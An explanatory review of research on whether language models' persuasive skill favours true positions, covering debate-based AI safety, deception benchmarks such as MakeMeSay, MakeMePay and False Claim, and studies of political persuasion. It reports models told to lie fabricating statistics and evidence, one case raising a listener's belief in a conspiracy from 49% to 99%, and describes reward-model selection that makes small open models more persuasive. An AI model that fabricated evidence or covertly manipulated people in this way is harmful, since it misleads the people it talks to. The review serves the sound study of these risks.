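# Persuasive Skill and Truth in Language Models

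## What it would mean for persuasion to track truth

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Companies then train them further to hold conversations and follow instructions. In conversations of a few minutes, these models have shifted people's views on political issues, election candidates, vaccines and conspiracy theories. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ranks them as at least as persuasive as human experts. Researchers have not settled whether this persuasive skill favours true positions or works for any position a model is told to defend.

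In most experiments on the question, a persuader, which can be a model or a person, argues for an assigned side, a position that the researchers picked and that may be true or false. A listener reports a belief before and after the argument, usually as a number from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the average movement towards the assigned side.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used thirty quiz questions with known answers. One asked whether more people live in the northern or the southern hemisphere; the answer is the northern, by a wide margin. The team had the same model argue for either answer, depending on the participant, and told it that it could lie and that correctness did not matter. The team's guide for labelling the transcripts lists the claim that 90% of people live in the northern hemisphere as an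 example of evidence for the correct answer, and the same claim about the southern hemisphere as an example of a fabricated fact.

Suppose a listener who had no idea of the answer comes away convinced. Whether that person has learned anything about where people live depends on how often the model would have succeeded in arguing for the opposite answer, which no single conversation can show.

### A true conclusion, accurate claims, valid reasoning, a changed mind

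People who call an argument good may mean that its conclusion is true, that its facts are accurate, that the conclusion follows from those facts, or that it persuaded its audience. In the quiz experiments, no two of these qualities always occur together.

One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother or rougher than the ball. Even when defending the correct answer, the model repeatedly said Mount Everest would be about 0.15 mm high on a 57 mm ball, when the right figure is about 0.04 mm. So a listener could reach a true conclusion through a false claim. Some of the human persuaders made worse errors, defending a correct answer about a balloon in an accelerating car by claiming that helium defies gravity.

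Accurate claims can also lead to a false conclusion, and using them to mislead people is called paltering. Another question concerned the belief that sinks drain in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. The Coriolis effect is real and turns large weather systems, but it is far too weak to steer water in a sink. A persuader who mentions the effect and leaves out how weak it is misleads the listener with a true statement.

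Validity is also distinct from truth. In one quiz item, the premises were that everything dangerous is a weapon and that every weapon is a gun, and the conclusion was that everything dangerous is a gun. The inference is valid, but both premises are false. People can also change their minds without being given an argument. In one experiment, some participants saw only a line stating which answer the assistant thought was correct, and this shifted their views too, though less than a conversation did.

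These distinctions matter because a study usually measures only some of the four. Fact-checkers who score a model's separate statements measure claim accuracy, but a high score doesn't show that the conclusion is true. Before-and-after ratings measure whether people changed their minds. To find out whether persuasion tracks truth, a researcher has to relate those changes to the truth of the conclusion. The accuracy of the claims can at best suggest why that relationship is strong or weak.

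### Rational persuasion and manipulation

A second distinction concerns the persuader's method. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (published in final form as *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics*, 2026), reviewed competing definitions and proposed a set that other researchers have since adopted. They define persuasion as influencing people by appealing to their thinking or decision-making in a way they could in principle resist, which rules out coercion. Rational persuasion openly uses reason, evidence and sound argument, while manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how the other person decides. Deception is manipulation through false beliefs. Jones and Bergen also cite a test from earlier writers, that people who have changed their minds for reasons can retrace the change and stand by it, while people who discover they were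 manipulated feel "played".

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes much the same distinction between giving people reasons they can inspect and reject and using deceit to bypass that inspection. The distinction is blurry in practice. Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no sharp boundary, and give the selective use of facts as an example.

An honest persuader with incomplete evidence can reason someone into an error, so rational persuasion does not track truth by definition. The definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes close to guaranteeing that it does, since a rational persuader succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny, but that scrutiny depends on what the particular listener happens to know. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed,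 Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) ties rational persuasion closely to truth-seeking but still allows that it can do harm, for instance where people lack access to all the important information. Other kinds of persuasion can also produce true beliefs, as when a flatterer coaxes someone into a correct one.

The false hemisphere statistic is deception by Jones and Bergen's definitions, and therefore manipulation. Listeners have difficulty recognizing this because it looks like rational persuasion. It is a relevant figure, stated openly, that anybody could look up later. A rule of yielding only to reasons would not have protected them.

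### Truth advantage and evidential value

Two quantities describe how far persuasion tracks truth. The truth advantage is the persuasive effect when the assigned side is true minus the effect when it is false. If a model moves listeners 12 points towards true positions and 9 points towards false ones, its truth advantage is 3 points. Evidential value is the share of listeners the persuader convinces when its side is true, divided by the share it convinces when its side is false.

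The ratio matters because of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Here the evidence is the bare fact that the listener ended up convinced:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(convinced | true) / P(convinced | false)

The prior odds are the odds that the persuader's side is true before anyone has argued for it, and the vertical bar means "given that the side is". The fraction at the end is the evidential value. When it equals 1, the fact that the listener became convinced is not evidence for or against that side.

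In an invented example, an older model convinces 60% of its listeners when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, while a newer model convinces 90% and 80%. Each model argues the true side in 100 conversations and the false side in another 100, so the prior odds that it is right are even.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced when its side is true | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Convinced when its side is false | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
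| Truth advantage, in share convinced | 30 points | 10 points |
| Evidential value | 2 | 1.125 |
| Chance that its side is true, given a convinced listener | 67% | 53% |

The last row follows from the formula or from counting. The older model convinces 90 listeners, 60 of them of something true. The newer one convinces 170, but only 90 of them of something true. The newer model is therefore more persuasive but a worse guide to the truth, since a listener it has convinced is barely more likely to be right than someone who tossed a coin.

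The truth advantage and the evidential value measure slightly different things. A third model that convinced 90% of listeners when right and 60% when wrong would match the older model's truth advantage of 30 points, but its ratio would be 1.5, and the chance that its side was true when it convinced someone would be only 60%. The truth advantage is the better measure of what happens to listeners as a group. If every question has two possible answers and listeners who resist the model adopt the opposite one, the older model leaves 65% of its listeners with the right answer and the newer one leaves 55%. A failure to convince is also evidence that the model's side is false. This evidence is slightly stronger for the newer model, whose side has a 33% chance of being true after a failure, against 36% for the older, but the newer model fails in only 30 of its 200 conversations.

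Most people who consult a model in ordinary life are not hearing it argue a randomly assigned side, so the prior odds that it is right matter a great deal. Suppose the newer model chooses its own side and chooses correctly 95 times in 100. The odds in its favour start at 19 to 1, and convincing a listener raises the probability that it is right only from 95% to about 95.5%. The listener has good grounds for belief, but almost all of them come from the model's record rather than from how compelling the argument was. That record no longer applies if somebody with an interest in the outcome picks the side.

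Any measured advantage for the truth is also hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that in their experiments the true answer was always the one the model would give to a neutral question. Models may simply argue better for their own default answers. If so, they would argue better for the wrong answer whenever their default is wrong, whether because of misleading training data or because their developers biased them.

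### The case that truth has an edge

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives the classical argument that persuasion tracks truth. He wrote that people have a natural instinct for what is true and usually arrive at it. He also held that true and just things tend by nature to prevail over their opposites, so when a court decides wrongly, the fault lies with the speakers who argued the better side badly. He thought a speaker should be able to argue either side of a question, but denied that the facts support both sides equally well. On this view, truth should benefit when everyone argues more skillfully, because the side with more support from the facts gains most from learning to use them.

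Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) gave the modern version in *AI safety via debate*, which proposes that two AI systems argue before a human judge, who must decide which is right. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," because a lie has to be consistent with the surrounding facts. In their example, both debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot. Alice truthfully reports a cat and points to its green eye. Bob, who must maintain that the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would show green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle she has marked, so Bob has to invent another explanation. Each new explanation gives Alice something else to attack, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel that she can reveal.

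For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false too. Bob names that half, Alice has to divide it in the same way, and so on. After about thirty rounds, they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge can check that number, and so can catch a false total without being able to count all the primes.

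When Irving and colleagues tried the photograph game informally with people, the honest player usually won. They still said their claim was an empirical matter and might hold in some settings but fail in others.

A related argument requires a competent listener but no opponent. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) set it out in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* before testing it. The argument is that people are less gullible than is commonly believed and are moved more by strong arguments than by weak ones, and that true claims have more and better evidence behind them. Once models have made arguments very easy to produce, persuasion should depend on the quality of the arguments, which should favour the truth. Some false positions are indeed hard to defend consistently. In one quiz question, a sourdough starter doubles in size daily and fills its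 jar on day 10, so the jar is half full on day 9. When Jones and colleagues assigned the model the answer "day 5", it gave up its position in 54% of the conversations.

### The case that it has none

Plato's *Gorgias* makes the classical case that persuasive skill does not by itself track truth. Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, boasts that he has talked patients into treatments their own doctors could not get them to accept, and that an orator would beat a doctor before an assembly choosing a public physician. Socrates gets him to admit that the orator is more convincing than the doctor only to people who do not know medicine. Gorgias's patients were right to take the treatment, but nothing in his rhetorical skill made him argue for the right conclusion. He happened to be doing so in those cases.

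In conversation, an honest persuader has to use evidence that exists, while a liar can invent the study or statistic that the listener would find decisive. Costello and colleagues raise the possibility that models could therefore be more persuasive when arguing for falsehoods than for truths. In one of their conversations, a participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o, instructed to argue for the theory, fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which the model rebutted the false claims, lowered it to 10%. In this single case, the lie was easy to refute, as Irving and colleagues would predict, but the participant did not refute it without help.

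Listeners could hardly be expected to check the claims they hear. The models in these experiments made about 35 claims per conversation, roughly a dozen of them concrete, checkable and relevant to the theory under discussion. Someone in the middle of a chat has no time to look up a dozen facts, and can judge only whether they sound right and are consistent with each other. True answers do not always sound right. For example, persuaders in the quiz experiments found it harder to defend the theorem that the repeating decimal 0.999… equals exactly 1 than to argue against it.

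Even with an opponent present, refuting a false claim may be harder than the slogan suggests. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false count, so he must be able to count the primes himself. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) identified this as a weakness of the original scheme, because the honest side might need a number of computing steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They designed new rules under which the honest side can win with a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially more. This fixes the weakness for problems that debaters can break into precise steps, but it does not address a judge who favors arguments that agree with prior beliefs, a bias that Irving and colleagues listed among their own concerns.

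Most arguments that truth has an advantage in persuasion assume the listener has some help, such as an opponent who knows the facts, a way to check the last disputed point, or enough knowledge to notice a contradiction. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often has none of these. The theoretical case for such an advantage is therefore much stronger for debates before an informed judge than for ordinary private conversations, where the model argues alone.

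### How a model comes to argue for any side

People who defend a position they think is false have to overcome some reluctance and risk their reputation. Language models face neither deterrent, as Jones and Bergen note, and could keep arguing for a weak or immoral position under pressure that might make a person balk.

A language model learns to persuade in stages, none of which requires the claim it argues for to be true. It first learns to predict text, including sermons, adverts, court pleadings, campaign speeches and forum quarrels on opposing sides of many disputes. To predict the next sentence of a flat-earth pamphlet well, it must learn how such pamphlets argue, even though their conclusion is false. Developers then apply post-training, which is further training that shapes how the model behaves. They reward the model for following instructions and for giving answers that people rate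 highly, and they can also reward it directly for changing minds. Finally, a user or company writes a prompt that names a side, and the model argues for that side because it has learned that requests to persuade someone of a claim are followed by arguments for it.

Jones and Bergen define strategic deception in a way that doesn't depend on whether a model can have beliefs or intentions, which is disputed. They call deception strategic when a system can produce true output under one set of instructions or rewards but produces misleading output under another. The quiz model fits that definition because it could answer the questions correctly when nobody had assigned it a side.

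Post-training can also teach a model to decline requests to persuade. Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's ability to persuade when it tries from its willingness to try when asked. A model may do worse on false positions because listeners notice the flaws in its arguments, or because it refuses to argue. If refusals explain the truth advantage, it will disappear once someone removes them.

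## Nine persuasion tests run on fifteen models, old and new

On most tests, newer and more capable language models argue more persuasively than older ones. But on tests that ask a model to deceive, some of the strongest models score low because they decline the task. It is still unknown whether newer models have a larger or smaller truth advantage, because researchers have compared generations of models on opinions, requests and falsehoods, but not on matching true and false positions.

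### Early comparisons with human writers

In April 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. They chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each. Five Claude models and a group of human writers produced arguments of about 250 words for these claims. The human writers weren't experts, but the most persuasive of them earned a bonus. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and then rated their support again.

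Among both small and large models, each new generation moved readers further than the one before. The human writers had the highest average, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Most readers either kept their rating or raised it by one point.

Each model wrote arguments under four different prompts, one of which allowed it to make up facts, statistics and sources. That prompt produced the most persuasive arguments. As a check, the team also had Claude 2 argue against indisputable facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes, and readers barely changed their minds. So people resisted falsehoods when they already knew the answer, but being allowed to invent evidence made the models more persuasive on subjects where readers knew too little to check it.

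*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that directly compared models with human persuaders. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the models were more persuasive than the humans by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no difference. But individual results varied a lot, and about three quarters of that variation was beyond what chance would produce.

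When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies one at a time in order of date, the running average rose from slightly below human level to about equal with it. Better models could explain the rise, but so could changes in the studies. The early ones gave people a single short message to read, while many of the later ones used conversations. After adjusting for format and subject, Hölbling and colleagues found the GPT-3 generation more persuasive than the GPT-4 generation, though they warn against relying on that figure because they had only twelve results. Still, if an adjustment can reverse the order of the generations, comparing results from separate studies is a poor way to find out whether models have improved, and old and new models need to be given the same tests.

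### The same tests for every model

In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published persuasion tests whose code was available on the same fifteen models. The oldest was Mistral 7B, a small French model from 2023. The five newest, all from 2026, were Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Mistral Medium 3.5 and the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

GPT-4.1 mini played the listener in every test that needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge. Neither was among the fifteen models tested, so no model persuaded or graded itself. In three of the original studies, each model played its own listener, so its score depended on both how well it persuaded and how well it resisted persuasion.

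The tests produce scores in different units, from dollars to points on a questionnaire, so the team compared only the order in which each test placed the models. They measured the agreement between two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula for n models is

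ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two orders. Suppose one test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four models have moved by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

The team also ranked the models by general capability, combining their scores on two tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions. The last column of the table shows how closely each persuasion test matched that ranking.

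| Test | The model's task | What the score measures | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win a listener over to a claim about a social or political issue | Change in the listener's support | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Explain why one of two arguments is the better choice for a speech | How often the judge prefers the explanation to one by GPT-4 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intentions | 0.63 |
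| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Rating from a program trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a secret codeword without noticing | Share of games won | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | The judge's rating of the attempt | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and get the listener to donate | Dollars donated, out of 100 | −0.04 |
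| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | How often the listener then gives that answer | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a debate among three models | Shift of the other two towards that answer | Left out as unreliable |

Dementaviciute and colleagues classify MakeMeSay, MakeMePay, False Claim and Mislead Debate as tests of manipulation and the other five as tests of rational persuasion. Benign Request is a borderline case because its prompt lists manipulative strategies that the model may use.

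### How far the rankings agree

Eight of the nine tests gave repeatable results. Mislead Debate did not, largely because a length limit cut the debaters' messages short. Across the other eight, the average correlation between two tests was 0.25. By the formula above, a model's positions on two tests typically differ by about five places out of fifteen, compared with about six if the rankings were unrelated. Random error explains little of this disagreement, since correcting for it raised the average correlation only to 0.29.

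Most of the agreement comes from the weaker models, because nearly every test places the smallest ones near the bottom. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten models released between 2023 and 2025, and zero among the five from 2026. So the tests can usually distinguish a strong persuader from a weak one, but they don't consistently identify the strongest of the newest models.

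More capable models tended to rank higher on all five tests of rational persuasion, although the link for Benign Request was not quite statistically significant. The Subjective Opinion ranking nearly matched the capability ranking. The four most capable models were all from 2026 and the least capable was the one from 2023, so the newer models generally argued better on these tests.

Most of the older models are also small, so age is not the only difference between the old and new models. Llama 3.3, a larger model from 2024, had a higher capability score than Mistral Medium 3.5 from 2026. The results therefore support the claim that capable models argue well more strongly than the claim that each new release argues better than the last.

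Some of the improvement may reflect general capability more than persuasive skill. When the team removed the part of each ranking that capability predicts, the correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to about zero. A more capable model may persuade more listeners partly because it stays coherent and on topic. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with human readers that traced most of larger models' advantage to coherence and staying on topic.

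### Why capable models scored badly on falsehoods

In the False Claim test, the model receives 120 factual questions, each with a false answer to defend. It writes eleven paragraphs of misleading evidence per question, each using a different strategy, such as an appeal to authority. The listener reads a paragraph and then answers the question. More capable models tended to be worse at getting the listener to give the false answer (correlation −0.57).

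The main reason is that they often declined to argue for the false claim. Claude Fable 5.1 declined 84% of the tasks, either by refusing outright or by failing to support the claim, while LG's EXAONE 4.0.1 declined only 12%. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of defending it. When it did defend the claim, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

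If corrections never mislead the listener, a model's score is the share of tasks it attempts multiplied by its success rate on those attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted about 36% of the tasks and succeeded on about 91% of those, so its score would be about 33%. A hypothetical model that attempted 88% of the tasks with the median success rate would score about 55%. It would rank far above GPT-5.6 Sol despite being much worse at defending a falsehood.

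The low scores of capable models are therefore mostly due to unwillingness rather than inability. When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that supported the false answer, more capable models did better on False Claim too, and the test's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. This suggests that defending a falsehood takes much the same skill as defending an opinion. The 91% may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, though. If it corrected the most blatant falsehoods and defended only the more plausible ones, its task was easier than that of models that defended nearly everything.

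Outright refusals also distorted other rankings. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused nearly every round of MakeMePay. Because the team scored refusals as zero, Claude Fable 5.1 was among the bottom two models on all three reliable tests of manipulation, even though it was among the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion. Leaving out refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.34.

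Refusals should count as failures if the question is what the public can do with a model today, but they should be left out if the question is what the model could do without its safeguards. Developers can measure ability more directly by testing a model before its final safety training, as OpenAI did with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, but outside researchers can usually test only the released model. Costello and colleagues had the same problem with human listeners. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, so its failure to spread them is not evidence that it would argue for them badly.

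### Simulated listeners and few tests

The listeners in all these tests were models, and a model may be persuaded by arguments that would not persuade a person. In 2024, Durmus and her colleagues at Anthropic had models rate persuasiveness, and the results did not correlate well with people's ratings. One reason they suspected was that models agree too readily with whatever they read.

Dementaviciute and colleagues could compare their judge with people on only one test, Rationale, where the two agreed in 77% of cases. They also repeated two tests with a Claude model as the listener, and the new rankings correlated with the old at 0.77 and 0.83. Changing the listener model therefore made a moderate difference, but changing the character it played could matter more. In Reduce Meat, if anything, persuaders that ranked higher against a receptive character had a slight tendency to rank lower against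 a stubborn one.

The contrast between rational persuasion and manipulation is also uncertain. The rational tests had an average correlation of 0.56 with each other, and the manipulative ones 0.03. But the team tried eighteen ways of sorting eight tests into groups, and with that many attempts, chance could easily produce a split this clear.

### Frontier models against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The first experiment, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4. Some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others talked to one that argued against raising the federal minimum wage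 from $7.25 to $15 an hour. A control group saw nothing about politics, and for the immigration issue, another group watched a short video of a person making the case.

On immigration, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The second comparison is weaker because the advertisement failed to display. Chen and colleagues instead took its effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted for differences between the participants. Without the adjustment, the advertisement's effect was 9.7 points, still less than the chatbots' effect.

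In that earlier experiment, an older Claude model was not significantly more persuasive than human campaign material. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models much more persuasive. However, the video advertisements in their comparison lasted less than a minute, while the conversations could last more than eight. The chatbots typically wrote about 600 words and could answer each objection as it came up. The comparison is useful to a campaign choosing between the two formats, but it does not by itself show that the models argue better than people. A fair test of skill would let human persuaders hold the same kind of conversation.

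The chatbots accepted the assigned side in every conversation in the first experiment and almost every one in the second, so the scores reflect their ability to persuade far more than their willingness to try.

The second experiment, in November 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and, again, Grok 4. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Averaged over both issues and both sides, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Claude had also come first on both issues in August, and Grok 4 had generally been the weakest.

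This ranking depends on the prompt, although Chen and colleagues call it stable. When the prompt simply told the models to persuade, GPT-5 moved opinion by 20.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 17.4. When it told them to rely on information, GPT-5 fell to 11.0 and Claude rose to 20.3. The standard errors are about three to five points, so even the order of the top two models is in doubt.

The two experiments also allow a rough comparison of successive models from the same company, because both included chatbots arguing against the wage increase and for the tuition policy. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

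| Models in August and November | Wage, August | Wage, November | Tuition, August | Tuition, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.9 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 11.7 | 14.0 | 19.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 14.1 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 25.2 |
| Grok 4 both times | 12.7 | 10.2 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

The raw changes are hard to interpret because the chatbots talked to people of all opinions in August, but in November only to people who disagreed with them, whose views had more room to shift. Grok 4 took part both times, so the other models can be compared with it. Relative to Grok 4, the other three companies' models did better in November on both issues. On the minimum wage, for example, GPT-4.1 was one point behind Grok 4, and GPT-5 was almost four points ahead. This fits with newer models being more persuasive, but most of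 the gains are within the margin of error. The gains also aren't independent, since a single unusually low result for Grok 4 in November would make all three competitors appear to have improved.

Larger shifts in opinion don't necessarily come from better arguments. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. Opinions shifted more when the chatbot urged the participant to act, for instance by phoning a state representative, and less when it challenged the participant's position. Citing sources and figures made no detectable difference. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may well start urging action because the participant already seems convinced.

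### Truth advantage across generations

These experiments cannot show whether the models were better at defending the truth, because questions such as whether the minimum wage ought to be $15 have no checkable answer. The nine automated tests can't show this either, since False Claim and Mislead Debate assign only wrong answers to defend, and the rest concern opinions, requests and games. No study has yet measured the truth advantage of successive generations of models on the same items.

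The False Claim results show how the answer might depend on refusals. If a model convinces 91% of listeners when defending a falsehood, it can do at most 9 points better when defending the truth, and its evidential value cannot exceed 1.1. If its refusals and corrections count as failures, its success rate with falsehoods drops to about 33%, so its truth advantage could be as high as 67 points and its evidential value as high as 3. A new model could therefore be a better guide to the truth than its predecessor while its safeguards work, but a worse one once someone bypasses them.

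Two studies with human listeners come close to making the missing comparison. Jones and colleagues measured truth advantages in several experiments, using GPT-5 in the last one because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. They suggest that the truth advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive. But they also switched from students to paid online participants for that experiment, dropped six questions and chose the remaining ones differently, so a change in the result could have several causes. Costello and colleagues tested GPT-4o and later models from four companies on conspiracy theories, but they recruited new participants for each study, and the participants chose their own theories.

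A proper test would give several generations of models the same questions, assign true and false sides at random, draw listeners from one population and report refusals separately. This is hard to do after the fact because companies keep retiring old models. Researchers could avoid the problem by using models they can download and keep.

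## Political arguments from 19 models and the accuracy of their claims

Fact-checkers can check the figures and studies a model cites when it argues for a tax increase, even though they can't settle whether the government should raise the tax. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for political positions with people in the UK, then checked the models' claims. Most of the prompts and training methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. However, the inaccurate claims don't seem to be what changed people's minds.

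### How the team measured persuasion and accuracy

The team ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, and *Science* published the results in December 2025. The published total is 76,977 participants, but only 42,357 different people took part because some were counted more than once. The conversations covered 707 political positions, balanced between left and right.

Each listener rated three statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for an assigned side, and then rated the same statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect was the difference between these listeners' average final rating and that of a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. The control group is useful because people's answers can change when they see the same question twice.

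GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than when it wrote a 200-word message. When the team contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, about two fifths of the persuasive effect remained.

To measure accuracy, the team used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the team counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. By this standard, 81% of the claims were accurate.

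Two professional fact-checkers also assessed 198 of the messages. Their average accuracy scores correlated with the model's at 0.84, and their claim counts at 0.87. But all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so this doesn't show that the automatic scoring was equally reliable for the other models.

### Model size and post-training

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used in its initial training. On average, the persuasive effect rose by 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computation. To separate the effect of size from that of post-training, they gave a group of downloadable models the same conversational training. The smallest moved opinion by 1.2 points and the largest, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, by 8.7.

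Among commercial models, each post-trained by its own developer, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. Grok-3 took an estimated twelve times as much computation to train as GPT-4o, but it moved opinion by 9.0 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The August 2024 version moved it by 8.6. The two GPT-4o versions are probably the same size, so the difference between them most likely comes from post-training. The team estimates that a developer would need about a hundred times as much computation to get the same gain from size alone.

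The team also tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. In the first, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no gain.

The second method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations and each listener's change in opinion, so that it could predict persuasion from the conversation so far. In a new conversation, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies at every turn. The reward model scored each draft for how persuasive it was likely to be, and the listener saw only the highest-scoring one. This process did not train the persuader, so the gain came entirely from choosing among replies it could already write.

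With the reward model, the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model, rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points. This is the 51% gain the study is known for, and it made the model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone could therefore build a persuasive model without going through a company that might refuse. Llama 3.1 405B improved less, by 28%, and the commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, from a starting level of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' drafts may have been too similar to give the reward model much choice.

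### Prompts and personal details

In every conversation, the persuader's prompt contained one of eight strategies, chosen at random. The table shows the results from the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

| Strategy | What the prompt asked for | Checkable claims per conversation | Persuasive effect compared with the basic prompt, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Many facts and pieces of evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
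| Combined | Any mixture of the other strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Debate | Techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic | To be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | 0 |
| Storytelling | Personal experiences and narratives | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Norms | Evidence that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeals to the listener's own moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Deep canvassing | Drawing out the listener's views before arguing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

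Across all three experiments, the information prompt moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Storytelling and deep canvassing might work better for human persuaders than for chatbots, since people may not believe that a chatbot has personal experiences or is really listening. The information prompt's advantage doesn't hold for every model. Chen and colleagues later found that a similar prompt made GPT-5 much less persuasive.

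Tailoring arguments to each listener, which many people have worried models will do, added 0.4 points to the persuasive effect on average and never more than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by giving models the listener's initial rating and reasons, and in some conditions also details such as age, education and party.

### Claim density as the main mechanism

Claim density is the number of checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. Prompting strategies with a higher claim density were generally more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, but with so few strategies the true value could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

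This rate fits some of the other results well. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 17 more claims per conversation than the August 2024 version. At 0.3 points per claim, we would expect it to be about 5.1 points more persuasive, and the actual difference was 5.0.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Choosing replies with the reward model made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would be worth about 0.3 points. Most of the gain must have come from some other quality of the replies. The norms prompt produced nearly as many claims as the debate prompt but was two points less persuasive, so what the claims are about also matters.

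Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions and 75% among the commercial models, more than any other factor they studied. In line with this, strategies that more listeners said had taught them a lot also changed more minds, though people may be more inclined to say they learned something after being persuaded.

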